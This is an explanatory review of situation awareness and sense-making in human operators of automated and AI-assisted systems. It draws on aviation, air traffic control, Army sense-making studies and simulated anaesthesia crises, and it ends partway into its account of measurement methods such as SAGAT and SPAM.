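# Situation awareness and sense-making in people who operate AI-assisted systems

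## What is situation awareness?

Situation awareness (SA) is knowing what is present in a changing situation, what it means for one's goals and what is likely to happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term mainly for operators. An operator is responsible for a changing process, such as a flight, a traffic sector, a reactor or a vehicle, and either controls it directly or supervises a machine that does. The idea developed in military aviation in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to surgery, process control, driving, sport and the emergency services.

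Situation awareness (SA) is what a person knows about a situation at a given moment. Sense-making, a related idea with its own literature, is the effort to find and revise an explanation of events. Machines have long done part of an operator's work, and AI systems now watch, interpret and act where people once did all three, but the person usually remains responsible. SA matters so much in the study of automation because operators can notice that a system has gone wrong, and take over from it, only if they have a correct picture of a process they no longer run by hand.

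### Why aviation needed the term

The idea of situation awareness (SA) began with fighter pilots. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* reprints several definitions from the 1980s, and the early ones are about air combat. In 1982, Tolk and Keether defined SA as the ability to picture where friendly and enemy aircraft and surface threats were and where they would be next. McKinnon's 1986 definition lists where everyone is and what they are doing, what the pilot's own formation knows and can do, what other formations know and intend, and which of these facts the pilot lacks. The last item is easy to overlook, but knowing which facts are missing allows the pilot to look for them.

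Airliners brought a different problem. Manufacturers replaced rows of dials with computer screens, the "glass cockpit", and gave crews a flight management system, a computer that flies a route the pilots have typed in. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, Mica Endsley said these systems made navigation far more accurate but also led to programming mistakes and mode errors. In a mode error, the pilot gives a command that would be right in one mode of the automation while another mode is active. Endsley gave the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

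By the early 1990s the concept had its own conferences. Gilson, Garland and Koonce, in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the proceedings of a 1993 meeting in Orlando, blamed lost SA for well-known accidents, including the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401 in the Florida Everglades. Richard Pew, a psychologist who spoke at the meeting, called SA the buzzword of the decade and attributed the interest to allegations that automation was taking SA away.

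Endsley cites a 1991 review by Hartel, Smith and Prince, which found that problems with SA were the leading causal factor in 175 military aviation mishaps. Endsley's own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 attributed 88% of those involving human error to problems with SA. In both reviews, analysts identified poor SA as a cause after the fact, and critics dispute whether that label explains anything. Still, the figures persuaded people that SA deserved research money.

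### The definition and its three levels

Most researchers use Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness (SA), which has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, within a certain area and period (Level 1), comprehending what those elements mean (Level 2), and projecting what will happen to them in the near future (Level 3). Pew, in the volume by Gilson and colleagues, liked the definition because it covers a pilot's sense of position and works equally well for systems that never move, such as a nuclear power plant with its display of safety parameters.

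What counts as an element depends on the job. For aircraft, Endsley listed elements under five headings: geography, position and motion, the aircraft's own systems, the weather, and (for military crews) tactics. Fuel illustrates the levels. Knowing the quantity in the tanks is Level 1, understanding that it is low for the planned route is Level 2, and projecting how many more minutes and miles it allows is Level 3. If an instrument displays only the quantity, the pilot has to work out Levels 2 and 3.

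An example from air traffic control illustrates the levels. Two aircraft are flying at 480 knots at the same altitude on perpendicular courses. One is 40 nautical miles from the point where the courses cross, and the other is 38. The controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart.

The positions, altitudes, headings and speeds are Level 1. They don't look alarming yet, because the aircraft are about 55 miles apart. Level 2 is recognizing that the two are in conflict, because they share an altitude and will reach the same place at nearly the same time. Level 3 is projecting how close they will come, and when. At 480 knots each aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so after t minutes one is 40 − 8t miles from the crossing point and the other 38 − 8t. Their courses are perpendicular, so the square of the distance between them is (40 − 8t)² + (38 − 8t)². That sum is smallest when 8t equals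 39, after about 4.9 minutes, when the distance is the square root of 2, or about 1.4 miles. The controller has to act before the aircraft break the 5-mile limit, which happens earlier, after roughly 4 minutes and 27 seconds.

If the second aircraft were instead 32 miles from the crossing, the picture on the screen would hardly change, but the closest approach would be 5.7 miles and the controller could leave both aircraft alone. A controller with perfect Level 1 knowledge could miss the difference. The example also shows that Levels 2 and 3 overlap, since nobody can recognise a conflict between two distant aircraft without looking ahead a little. It is still useful to distinguish knowing that the two aircraft are a problem (Level 2) from knowing how serious the problem is and how soon it will occur (Level 3).

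### How awareness forms

Endsley turned the definition into a full model in 1995, in a special issue of the journal *Human Factors*. *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2008) reviews Endsley's 1995 articles on theory and measurement. It describes them as a consolidation of the previous decade's research and traces the concept's later use in training, error analysis and design. *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* (Stanton, Salmon and Walker) reports that the theory paper had about 2,250 citations by February 2016 and ranks it among the most cited papers in ergonomics.

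The model begins with the operator's goal. An air traffic controller who wants to keep aircraft apart looks at altitudes and converging tracks, but looks at the arrival queue when asked to get a delayed flight down quickly. The goal also determines which mental model, or lasting knowledge of how a system works, the operator uses to interpret the present situation. The controller also uses this knowledge to decide where to look, since someone who knows how conflicts arise knows which pairs of aircraft to compare.

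An operator's attention follows goals, but a flashing alert or an unexpected voice on the radio can also capture it, and what the operator then perceives may show that a different goal has become urgent. Endsley describes a constant alternation between goal-driven processing, in which the operator searches for what the current task needs, and data-driven processing, in which a salient cue interrupts that search. Operators need data-driven processing to notice unexpected events and goal-driven processing to avoid reacting to every cue.

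Operators also use the mental model to interpret what they perceive. An experienced operator often matches what he or she sees to a familiar pattern and understands it at once. Operators use the same model to project what will happen next. The controller knows what aircraft do without further instructions, and so can predict where these two will be in five minutes. The resulting picture also affects the choice of goal, because a projected conflict makes the delayed arrival a lower priority. The levels therefore need not occur in order, since an operator who has made a projection may go back to collect another Level 1 fact.

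The National Academies' expert committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes a mental model, which is general and fairly stable, from a situation model, which needs constant updating. For example, an air traffic controller's mental model includes the knowledge that heavy jets climb slowly in hot weather, while the situation model includes the fact that a particular heavy jet is now passing 31,000 feet, which will no longer be true in a few seconds.

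The main limits on situation awareness are attention and working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information at any one moment. Endsley expects these limits to affect novices and people in novel situations most, because they have no ready pattern and must work out the meaning piece by piece. Experts are less constrained. Stanton and colleagues go further and argue, from research on chess players among others, that a better mental representation is a sparser one, so an expert's picture may match the scene less closely, item for item. However, Endsley notes that although highly practised, automatic processing needs little attention, it leaves people less aware of cues that do not fit.

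Pew's contribution to Gilson and colleagues shows how the limit works on a flight deck, using a theory of memory that Sanford and Garrod devised to explain how people understand text. In this theory, a few items are in the focus of thought. The wider representation of the current task is outside that focus but quick to reach, and everything else the person knows takes effort or a strong cue to recall. A pilot tracking the glideslope, the radio beam that guides a landing aircraft down, therefore notices a deviation at once and an odd engine noise fairly quickly, but has trouble taking in an unrelated radio message.

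Pew applied this to the Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on takeoff at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps not set. According to Pew, air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps. Then the runway changed, the crew were unsure which taxiway to use, and they received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, they mistook the symptoms for wind shear and responded accordingly. Pew calls the mistake understandable because wind shear was fresh in their minds and the symptoms were similar. The crew lacked a Level 1 fact, the position of the flaps, and so reached a wrong but reasonable Level 2 conclusion.

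### Awareness, assessment, decision and performance

Endsley uses SA to mean the knowledge a person has of a situation, and calls the process of acquiring it situation assessment. Pew, in the volume by Gilson and colleagues, notes that assessment takes effort and so competes with the operator's other tasks, while the knowledge it produces governs those tasks. Pilot trainers care mostly about the process, but display designers need to understand both. Smith and Hancock's rival model, which Stanton and colleagues present alongside Endsley's, does not separate the knowledge from the process. It treats SA as a continuing cycle in which knowledge directs action, action changes or samples the environment, and the environment corrects the knowledge.

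SA is also separate from the decision that follows it. The controller who has projected a closest approach of 1.4 miles still has to choose whether to climb, turn or slow one of the aircraft. If the aircraft 40 miles out could slow to 420 knots immediately, the two would pass about 5.1 miles apart, which is legal but leaves almost no margin. A controller with flawless SA might still pick that option and regret it, because the choice also depends on training, procedures and nerve.

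SA is even more distinct from performance. Stanton and colleagues credit Adams, Tenney and Pew with the point that a person can have good SA and still be a poor pilot because of weak motor skills or a bad attitude, and that in automated flight a person can perform well with minimal SA. The second case is the troublesome one, because when the machine does the work correctly, good results don't show what the supervisor knows. SA does tend to go with good performance. The National Academies report that Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. But that count doesn't by itself show how often researchers looked for the link and failed to find it.

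Judging SA also requires a standard for what the operator ought to have known. Pew proposed three grades, which Charles Billings restated in a commentary for the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Ideal SA matches the real situation perfectly, and Billings thinks it is unattainable because nobody can know in advance what hindsight would show. Attainable SA is what a perfect observer could get from the information available. Actual SA is what the operator has. If expert operators regularly fall short of attainable SA, Billings reasons, then either the displays present the information badly or nobody has taught the operators where to find it and how to read it. If attainable SA falls well short of ideal SA, the most common reason is that the designer never made the information available, which training can't fix.

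### Teams

Few operators work alone. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every team member has the SA their responsibilities require. Shared SA, a narrower concept, is the degree to which members have the same SA on matters that more than one of them needs to know. The National Academies use both definitions and point out that, under the first, it doesn't help for someone on the team to have a piece of information if the person who needs it does not.

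Suppose the two converging aircraft come from different sectors, and the controller handing over the second aircraft knows that it will stay at its present altitude. The receiving controller believes it is about to descend and sees no conflict. Someone on the team knows each necessary fact, but team SA has still failed. Shared SA has failed as well, because both controllers need to know the altitude. They don't need to share everything, however. The first controller may be watching a thunderstorm 100 miles behind the aircraft, which the receiving controller doesn't need to know about. Giving every fact to every team member would overload them.

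Other researchers, including Stanton and colleagues, attribute SA to the whole system. They count the knowledge that instruments and computers hold as well as what people know, so an autopilot or a radar display contributes to the awareness of the flight. The older usage has an advantage here because it focuses on what the responsible person knows, which is the knowledge most at risk when people start working with a machine.

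### What part of the work a machine does

The word "automation" is too broad for questions about awareness. It covers both a screen that dims irrelevant traffic and a computer that turns an aircraft by itself, which leave the controller with very different jobs. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing automated functions into four stages, modelled on the stages by which a person processes information. The example of the converging aircraft illustrates each stage.

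| Stage | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Filters or highlights data | The display dims traffic at other altitudes, and the two aircraft stand out |
| Information analysis | Assesses the situation | A conflict detector computes a closest approach of 1.4 miles in 4.9 minutes |
| Decision and action selection | Advises or chooses | The system recommends slowing the farther aircraft |
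| Action implementation | Acts | The system transmits the new speed and the aircraft's computer flies it |

The machine can have more or less authority at any stage, an idea that goes back to a scale Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the advising stage, for instance, a system with little authority offers several solutions and waits for the controller to choose. One with more authority picks a solution and carries it out unless the controller objects in time, and one with the most authority decides without the controller's input.

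The degree of automation rises when the machine's work reaches a later stage or when the machine has more authority within a stage. A system that highlights the two aircraft and also computes their closest approach has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights them. The degree provides only a ranking, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, a filter that removes traffic from the screen with no way to get it back has great authority at an early stage, while an adviser that suggests a speed the controller may ignore has little authority at a late stage, and no rule determines which is more automated.

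Endsley divides the work differently, using a ten-level scale from manual control to full automation that assigns four roles (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, implementing it) to the human, the computer or both. David Kaber has questioned whether the stages-and-levels approach is much use to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of the concerns. The four stages are still a good way to describe what an operator no longer does.

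They also correspond roughly to the levels of SA. A filter takes over part of the work of perception. The conflict detector supplies comprehension and projection, so the controller can read "1.4 miles" off the screen without comparing the two tracks. The controller must also be aware of the machine itself. Endsley's lists of what a pilot must know include the modes of the automation, and the National Academies add an AI system's status, its current and projected performance and the information it has. If the conflict detector extends every track in a straight line, and one of the two pilots has clearance to turn in three minutes, the figure of 1.4 miles is wrong. The controller can discount it only if they know about the turn and know that the detector has no record of it.

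## How does sense-making differ from situation awareness?

A controller who distrusts a conflict detector's figure has to work out what is going on, and may have to give up an explanation that seemed good a minute ago. Researchers call this effort sense-making. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* and a companion essay, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) describe situation awareness (SA) as the state of knowledge a person reaches, and sense-making as the process of reaching it, including the strategies people use and the obstacles they run into.

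Endsley's theory already calls the process of gaining situation awareness "situation assessment". If sense-making differs from situation awareness only in being the process rather than the product, then it is the same as situation assessment, and one of the two terms is unnecessary. Whether sense-making and situation awareness differ in any other way depends on how sense-making is supposed to work and how good the evidence for it is.

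### Weick's account

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, popularised the term "sense-making". His 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* is about groups and companies more than single operators. Weick argued that people in a confusing situation construct a meaning rather than discover one that was already there. They pick out a few cues from events, tell a story that connects them, act on the story, and see what their action reveals.

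The story has to be plausible but need not be accurate. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, quote a later article in which Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld defend this on the grounds that a plausible story keeps people moving, which produces new information they can use to improve the story. Hindsight matters because people understand their actions largely by looking back at them. An action that seemed right at first can gradually become wrong as events go on, and the people who took it find this out only afterwards.

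Weick's best-known case is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which killed 13 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in. They had managed ravine fires many times before and expected to manage this one. When the fire moved toward them, they did not drop their tools or obey the order to shelter in an escape fire, a patch of ground deliberately burned clear. Weick called this a collapse of sense-making.

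Morrison and colleagues think "collapse" is the wrong word. They follow Scott Snook, who studied how American F-15 pilots shot down American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The pilots had visual, auditory and tactical information that suggested a hostile Iraqi helicopter, and they were making sense of it right up to the moment they fired. The choice of word matters in practice because someone needs to restart sense-making that has stopped, but if people are already making sense of events through a wrong interpretation, more sense-making will only reinforce it.

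### The data/frame model

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, extended the idea of sense-making from organisations to individual minds. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* describes his resulting data/frame model as the theory with the most traction in Klein's field, naturalistic decision making. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* summarises sense-making as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data".

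A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), the final report of the Army project that produced the model, explains how a frame and data shape each other. One or two striking cues, called anchors, bring a frame to mind. The frame then determines which other signals matter, how they relate and what to look for next. What the person finds may add detail to the frame or cast doubt on it.

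Information therefore counts as data only within a frame. For example, a 300-foot jump in an aircraft's altitude readout is important to a controller who believes the aircraft is level, but hardly matters to one who has just cleared it to climb.

Sieck and colleagues also doubt that anyone, even an expert, has a complete mental model of a complicated, open-ended system. They think people know fragments, such as a local cause and effect or a rule of thumb, and assemble them into an explanation when they need one, usually because something has surprised them. Sense-making is therefore deliberate, unlike the instant pattern-matching an experienced operator uses to understand a familiar scene.

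### Six activities in one case

Sieck and colleagues describe six things people do with frames: elaborate, question, preserve, compare, seek and replace them. All six could occur in an invented case from air traffic control.

A controller believes that an airliner is flying level at 33,000 feet. In about two minutes another aircraft will cross its path at 35,000 feet, and the controller must keep the two at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. The altitude readout on the radar screen refreshes every 12 seconds.

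While nothing is wrong, the controller elaborates the frame. The controller infers from level flight that the crossing will be safe and that the crew will call before leaving their altitude, and so attends to other traffic. Then the readout changes to 33,300. That shouldn't happen in level flight, so the controller starts to question the frame.

The easiest response is to preserve the frame, which here is the controller's current explanation. A controller who sees an odd altitude readout can put it down to rough air or to a wrong figure from the transponder, the device that reports altitude to the ground. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments knowledge shields, because they protect a frame from awkward evidence. Preserving a frame can be reasonable, since the transponder may really be broken and a controller who dropped a good explanation at every odd readout would have no time for other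 work. It sounds like a fault in Sieck and colleagues' account because they list it alongside distortion and fixation.

The next figure is 33,600. The controller now has two frames to compare, a level aircraft with a bad transponder and a climbing aircraft with a good one, and needs evidence to tell them apart. A broken transponder might repeat the same altitude or send erratic ones, but a steady gain of 300 feet every 12 seconds matches a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. The controller asks the crew, who reply that they are passing 33,900 feet on the way to 37,000, as cleared.

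The aircraft will use up the spare height in four seconds, so the controller immediately sends it back down to 33,000 feet, which doesn't require knowing why it climbed. The controller still can't explain the climb, because nobody cleared this aircraft to climb and "as cleared" therefore fits neither frame. The controller looks for a new frame, using those two words as the anchor, and checks which flight was cleared to 37,000 feet. Another flight with an almost identical call sign received that clearance about a minute ago.

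The controller now replaces the old frame with a new one, in which the wrong crew took the instruction. This changes the meaning of earlier evidence. The controller had blamed a poor radio for the garbled reply to the clearance, but it now seems that two crews were answering at once. The flight that should have climbed is still level, which had seemed unremarkable and is now a second problem. The controller's goal has also changed, from checking a readout to sorting out two aircraft.

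Real episodes need not include all six activities or follow this order. Many end with elaboration, because the first frame was right.

### The Army studies

Klein's company, Klein Associates, developed the model for the US Army between 2001 and 2004. Most of the participants worked in information operations, which are military efforts to influence what opponents and local people believe.

In the first year, 12 specialists, six experts and six novices, read scenarios drawn from peacekeeping in Bosnia. Each scenario consisted of 11 to 17 situation reports, read one at a time, which included several storylines and some irrelevant messages. In one scenario, a neglected sewage problem at a refugee camp leads to cholera, which departing refugees carry to a second camp. All the participants looked for connections, even among the irrelevant messages. The experts found more connections and were more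 willing to doubt the reports. They also thought about what they could do to change the situation, while the novices treated it as a puzzle to solve.

Both groups used much the same strategies. The researchers concluded that teaching novices to think like experts would do little good, since novices were already trying to make the right kinds of connection but lacked knowledge.

The rest of the early evidence was less rigorous. The team interviewed seven experienced officers and reviewed older interviews with fire commanders, neonatal nurses and naval crews. It also collected 14 stories about getting lost while driving from volunteers among the company's own researchers. These cases can help suggest a theory, but the people building the theory also chose and interpreted them.

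Sieck and colleagues later reanalysed the first-year transcripts of 11 participants, five of them experts. The result they found most striking was that experts made sense of the situation before turning to decisions, whereas novices mixed the two. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if experts and novices did not differ (p = 0.101). Experts also devoted 22% of their remarks to decisions, compared with 11% for novices, and novices hedged more, but neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

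The transcripts also contained too little material to test the six activities separately, so the researchers coded for only three. Elaboration made up more than 60% of the sense-making remarks in both groups, questioning about a third, and comparison 5% or less. The "novices" had spent an average of 18 years in the Army and were new only to information operations.

The last experiments were larger, with 60 people: 20 civilians, 23 trained officers without field experience in information operations, and 17 officers with it. Colleagues had nominated four of the 17 as experts, though several participants, including some of the nominees, said the field was too new to have experts.

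One scenario concerned an Afghan governor who had met with enemies of the United States. In the real incident, most Americans took him for an enemy too, but he turned out to be building ties between local factions. Participants with field experience considered 1.41 explanations on average, inexperienced officers 0.78 and civilians 1.15, so the number did not rise steadily with experience. The share who said that Afghan culture mattered to the interpretation did, from 5% of civilians to 22% of inexperienced officers and 53% of participants with field experience.

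The other scenario was about a bus that took Serb college students to their classes in Kosovo. American troops had been escorting it with two armoured vehicles, and 60 to 80 students rode each day. The troops cut the escort to one vehicle, and ridership fell to between 50 and 60. They then replaced that vehicle with a lightly armed guard on the bus, and ridership fell to 10. In the real incident, the students' mothers were keeping them at home.

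Here the researchers were looking for a habit of questioning that Kevin Dunbar had found in experiments on scientific discovery. Dunbar asked people to work out how certain genes control others and gave them a wrong hypothesis to start from. People who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it.

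In the bus scenario, people with field experience were more likely to ask why the students had stopped riding, and more likely to ask whether somebody else was making the decision. The percentages in the report work out at five of the 17 people with field experience for each question, against three of the other 43 participants. The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.02), but each depends on the answers of eight people. The questions did not lead to the answer, which was that the family was deciding. Only three of the 60 participants suggested this, and experience made no difference. However, they were reading the scenario on paper and had nobody to ask.

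Sieck and colleagues claim only that the six activities are necessary and sufficient to cover the sense-making they observed. The studies make it credible that people do these things, and they suggest that experts ask better questions than novices about a surprise. They don't show that six is the right number, or that experts in other jobs would differ from novices in the same way.

### Guessing and testing in the operating room

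Better evidence on what separates good sense-making from bad comes from anaesthesia, where a wrong explanation has consequences within minutes. In the doctoral dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) studied trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

The patient is a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix out. The anaesthetist takes over the case and soon finds that her blood oxygen is falling because not enough air is reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little of the paralysing drug would explain that, but some evidence contradicts each of these. The true cause is a plug of mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, and treating anything else brings no lasting improvement.

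*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) gives the results for 39 advanced trainees, whom Rudolph had sorted into four groups by how they approached the problem. The last three columns show averages.

| Group | Trainees | Solved the airway problem | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
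| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The stalled trainees could hardly come up with a diagnosis, so they did almost nothing. The fixated ones settled quickly on a plausible diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same treatment. The largest group, the vagabonds, had plenty of ideas but moved from one to the next without testing any properly. Nine trainees formed a diagnosis, worked through the treatments and tests for it, and dropped it when those failed. Seven of these nine were the only trainees who got the patient breathing properly.

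Guessing early therefore helped only people who tested their guess, since the fixated trainees had also guessed early. Considering more possibilities, which is the standard advice against fixation, was not enough either, because the vagabonds considered more than anyone.

However, Rudolph sorted the trainees into the four groups afterwards, based on what they said and did, rather than assigning them strategies in advance. The number of treatment steps therefore partly defines the adaptive group, so we would expect that group to score highest on it. The difference in outcome is more informative, but the trainees who tested thoroughly may also have been better doctors in other ways. Rudolph attributes the failures to weak reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge, but one scenario is limited evidence for that.

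Fixation, at least, also occurs in other scenarios and among experienced anesthesiologists. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) tested ten trainees, ten teaching staff and ten private practitioners on a computer simulator, and 63% of them stuck with a diagnosis or plan that the evidence no longer supported.

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of the trainees' behaviour to explain why some fixated and others wandered. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009, *Academy of Management Review*) presents the theory. A simulated doctor holds a leading diagnosis with a plausibility P, between 0 and 1. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence. The weight w is (1 − P) raised to a power k, and a higher k means a more stubborn doctor. If the evidence actually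 supports the diagnosis to a degree C, the doctor reads its support as wC + (1 − w) and gradually moves P towards that value.

If P is 0.5 and the evidence is as bad as it can be, C is 0. With k at 0.15, the doctor reads the evidence as 0.10, and confidence in the diagnosis soon falls. With k at 0.5, the reading is 0.29, and confidence falls more slowly. With k at 1, the formula simplifies to P + C(1 − P), which can never be less than P, so evidence can raise the doctor's confidence in a wrong diagnosis or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

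The open-minded setting can lead a doctor to abandon the right diagnosis too early, because tests on the leading diagnosis take several minutes and an alternative gains appeal in the meantime. In the simulations, the fourth diagnosis is the right one, and a doctor with k at 0.15 reaches it but moves on to the next before the tests can confirm it. At the same value of k, doctors who tested quickly enough stayed with the right diagnosis, while slower ones kept switching.

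The model's fit to the trainees' behaviour does not independently confirm it, because Morrison and colleagues designed and adjusted the model with that behaviour in mind. They have shown that a single difference, in how quickly confidence shuts out evidence, could be enough to produce both kinds of failure. Their work also suggests that preserving a frame can be useful, because people need to hold on to an explanation long enough to test it. Training that only warns them against fixation could turn them into vagabonds.

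### Endsley's reply

By 2015, the relation between situation awareness (SA) and sense-making was an open question in human factors. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), introducing a journal's discussion of SA, asked whether SA is a process or a product and whether it is equivalent to sense-making. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, argued that published criticisms of the three-level model come from misreading it, and compared the model with newer ones, including sense-making.

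Endsley argues that the SA model already includes what sense-making researchers describe. On this view, sense-making is the laborious process people use to get from perception to comprehension when they don't recognize a familiar pattern. Endsley adds that sense-making mostly seeks to explain past events, whereas SA also includes projecting what is about to happen. Operators need this projection to act in time. In a commentary the same year, Wickens agreed about the misreadings and stressed that projection is both important and difficult.

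Endsley is largely right on the first point. In her 1995 theory, people alternate between goal-driven and data-driven processing, which is close to elaborating a frame and then questioning it. Mental models also serve many of the same functions in her theory that frames serve in Klein's. The process of reaching SA is therefore a major part of the theory, along with the end state.

The objection about looking forward applies more to Weick's account than to Klein's. In Klein's data/frame model, a frame gives people expectations, and a violated expectation is one reason they begin to question the frame. The controller in the altitude case was surprised because the frame of level flight had led them to expect a different readout. In the first Army study, too, experts anticipated problems more often than novices did.

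Some researchers combine situation awareness (SA) and sense-making. In *Situation Awareness Systems, States and Processes*, Lundberg (2015) proposes a framework in which SA includes both the frames a person is considering and what those frames imply about particular objects. The framework is based partly on an analysis of four air traffic control situations.

### When every reading is right

The real incident behind the Kosovo scenario is a good test of what difference remains, because the people in charge had excellent figures. The commander received the number of riders in daily briefings. Officers knew the route, the escort arrangements and the complaints, and they knew that a bomb had killed 17 people on a bus in 1999. They concluded that the students felt unsafe. Before reducing the escort, they had shown the students film from surveillance drones, invited them to wave at the aircraft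 and see themselves on the monitors, and put up posters promising that the peacekeepers could see them. The officers had assumed that college students decide for themselves whether to go to class. In fact their mothers were deciding, a possibility that even the officers' cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had not considered.

In SA terms, Level 1 was sound and Level 2 was wrong. At Level 3, an officer who simply extended the trend would have correctly predicted an almost empty bus without understanding why. A wrong explanation can accompany accurate forecasts like this one until somebody acts on it. The mistake would show only in predictions about what the Americans might do next, such as whether another film for the students would bring them back.

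The concept of SA therefore covers the failure, but it is less useful for explaining how the officers could have escaped from it. The crew at Detroit, who took off without their flaps set, were missing a fact that they knew to be important and could have checked in a second, whereas the officers in Kosovo didn't know what to ask. Endsley could reply that the mothers' opinion was one more element that nobody had perceived, and in hindsight that is true. But nobody had reason to treat it as an element until someone suspected that the students weren't the ones deciding. The data/frame model adds something here because it treats choosing what to look at as part of the problem.

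How much that matters depends on the job. When designers can say in advance what an operator needs to know, as they mostly can for keeping aircraft apart, the three levels of situation awareness cover nearly everything, and sense-making is a name for the harder parts of situation assessment. The altitude case is borderline, because any list of what a controller should know would include an aircraft's altitude but may not include which crew thought the last instruction was meant for them.

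## How can an operator's awareness and sense-making be measured?

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from an operator's answers, ratings, behaviour or bodily signals. Charles Billings, in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, considered situation awareness (SA) an abstraction that nobody could quantify, but accepted that researchers can measure how operators gather information and what they know as a result. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws together 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 measurement tools and finds little evidence about the quality of most of them. SAGAT, SPAM and SART have received the most attention.

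### Freezing the simulation

Endsley introduced the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) in 1988. Researchers first analyse the operator's goals, list what the operator needs to know and turn the list into questions. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks some of the questions. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers score the answers against the simulator's record.

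Suppose an air traffic controller is handling six aircraft, A to F, when the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks nine questions. For questions about the future, the correct answer is what would happen if nobody intervened.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Controller's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is A's altitude? | 33,000 feet | 33,000 feet | 1 |
| 1 | What is B's heading, within 15 degrees? | 90 degrees | 85 degrees | 1 |
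| 1 | What is C's speed, within 20 knots? | 480 knots | 420 knots | 0 |
| 2 | Which two aircraft are in conflict? | A and B | A and B | 1 |
| 2 | Which aircraft is not following its clearance? | D | None | 0 |
| 2 | Which aircraft has a storm on its route? | E | E | 1 |
| 3 | How close will A and B come, within 1 mile? | 1.4 miles | 2 miles | 1 |
| 3 | Which aircraft will leave the sector within 3 minutes? | C and F | F | 0 |
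| 3 | What will D's altitude be in 2 minutes, within 500 feet? | 29,000 feet | 31,000 feet | 0 |

The controller scores 2 out of 3 at Level 1, 2 out of 3 at Level 2 and 1 out of 3 at Level 3. Both Level 3 mistakes came from mistakes at the lower levels rather than from weak projection, which a total of 5 out of 9 wouldn't show. C is 22 miles from the edge of the sector and will get there in 2.75 minutes at its actual speed of 480 knots. The controller thought it was flying at 420 knots, which would take slightly more than 3 minutes, so the projection was sound but started from the wrong speed. D has clearance to stay at 31,000 feet but has just begun to descend at 1,000 feet a minute, which the controller hasn't noticed.

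One freeze also provides too little data, because a single lucky guess changes the score for a level by a third, so researchers combine answers from many freezes. Guessing matters most with yes-or-no questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) used six of these at each level in a flight simulation. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers, compared with the 3 expected from guessing. The levels are hard to separate even with carefully written questions. For example, Smith and colleagues' Level 2 questions include whether a radio communication will begin within the next 30 seconds, which is a prediction.

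Because the displays are blank, SAGAT tests memory as well as awareness. A controller who can't recall C's speed but knows where to find it on the screen is marked wrong. Memory may also fade during the questioning, although in experiments published in 1995, Endsley found that answers did not deteriorate over five or six minutes. She also found that freezes of up to two minutes had no measurable effect on later performance.

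Freezes may still affect how people work before they are questioned. Operators learn from the questions what the experimenters care about, and they have a reason to watch more closely if they expect more questions. Smith and colleagues' participants faced a freeze about every two minutes and earned money for each correct answer. They may have paid attention very differently from an operator supervising a reliable machine on a quiet night shift.

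### Asking during the work

The situation present assessment method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. A prompt tells the operator that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it when ready, then answers, looking at the screen if necessary. The experimenter times both the acceptance and the answer. A long delay before accepting suggests that the operator is busy, and a short delay between the question and a correct answer suggests good situation awareness.

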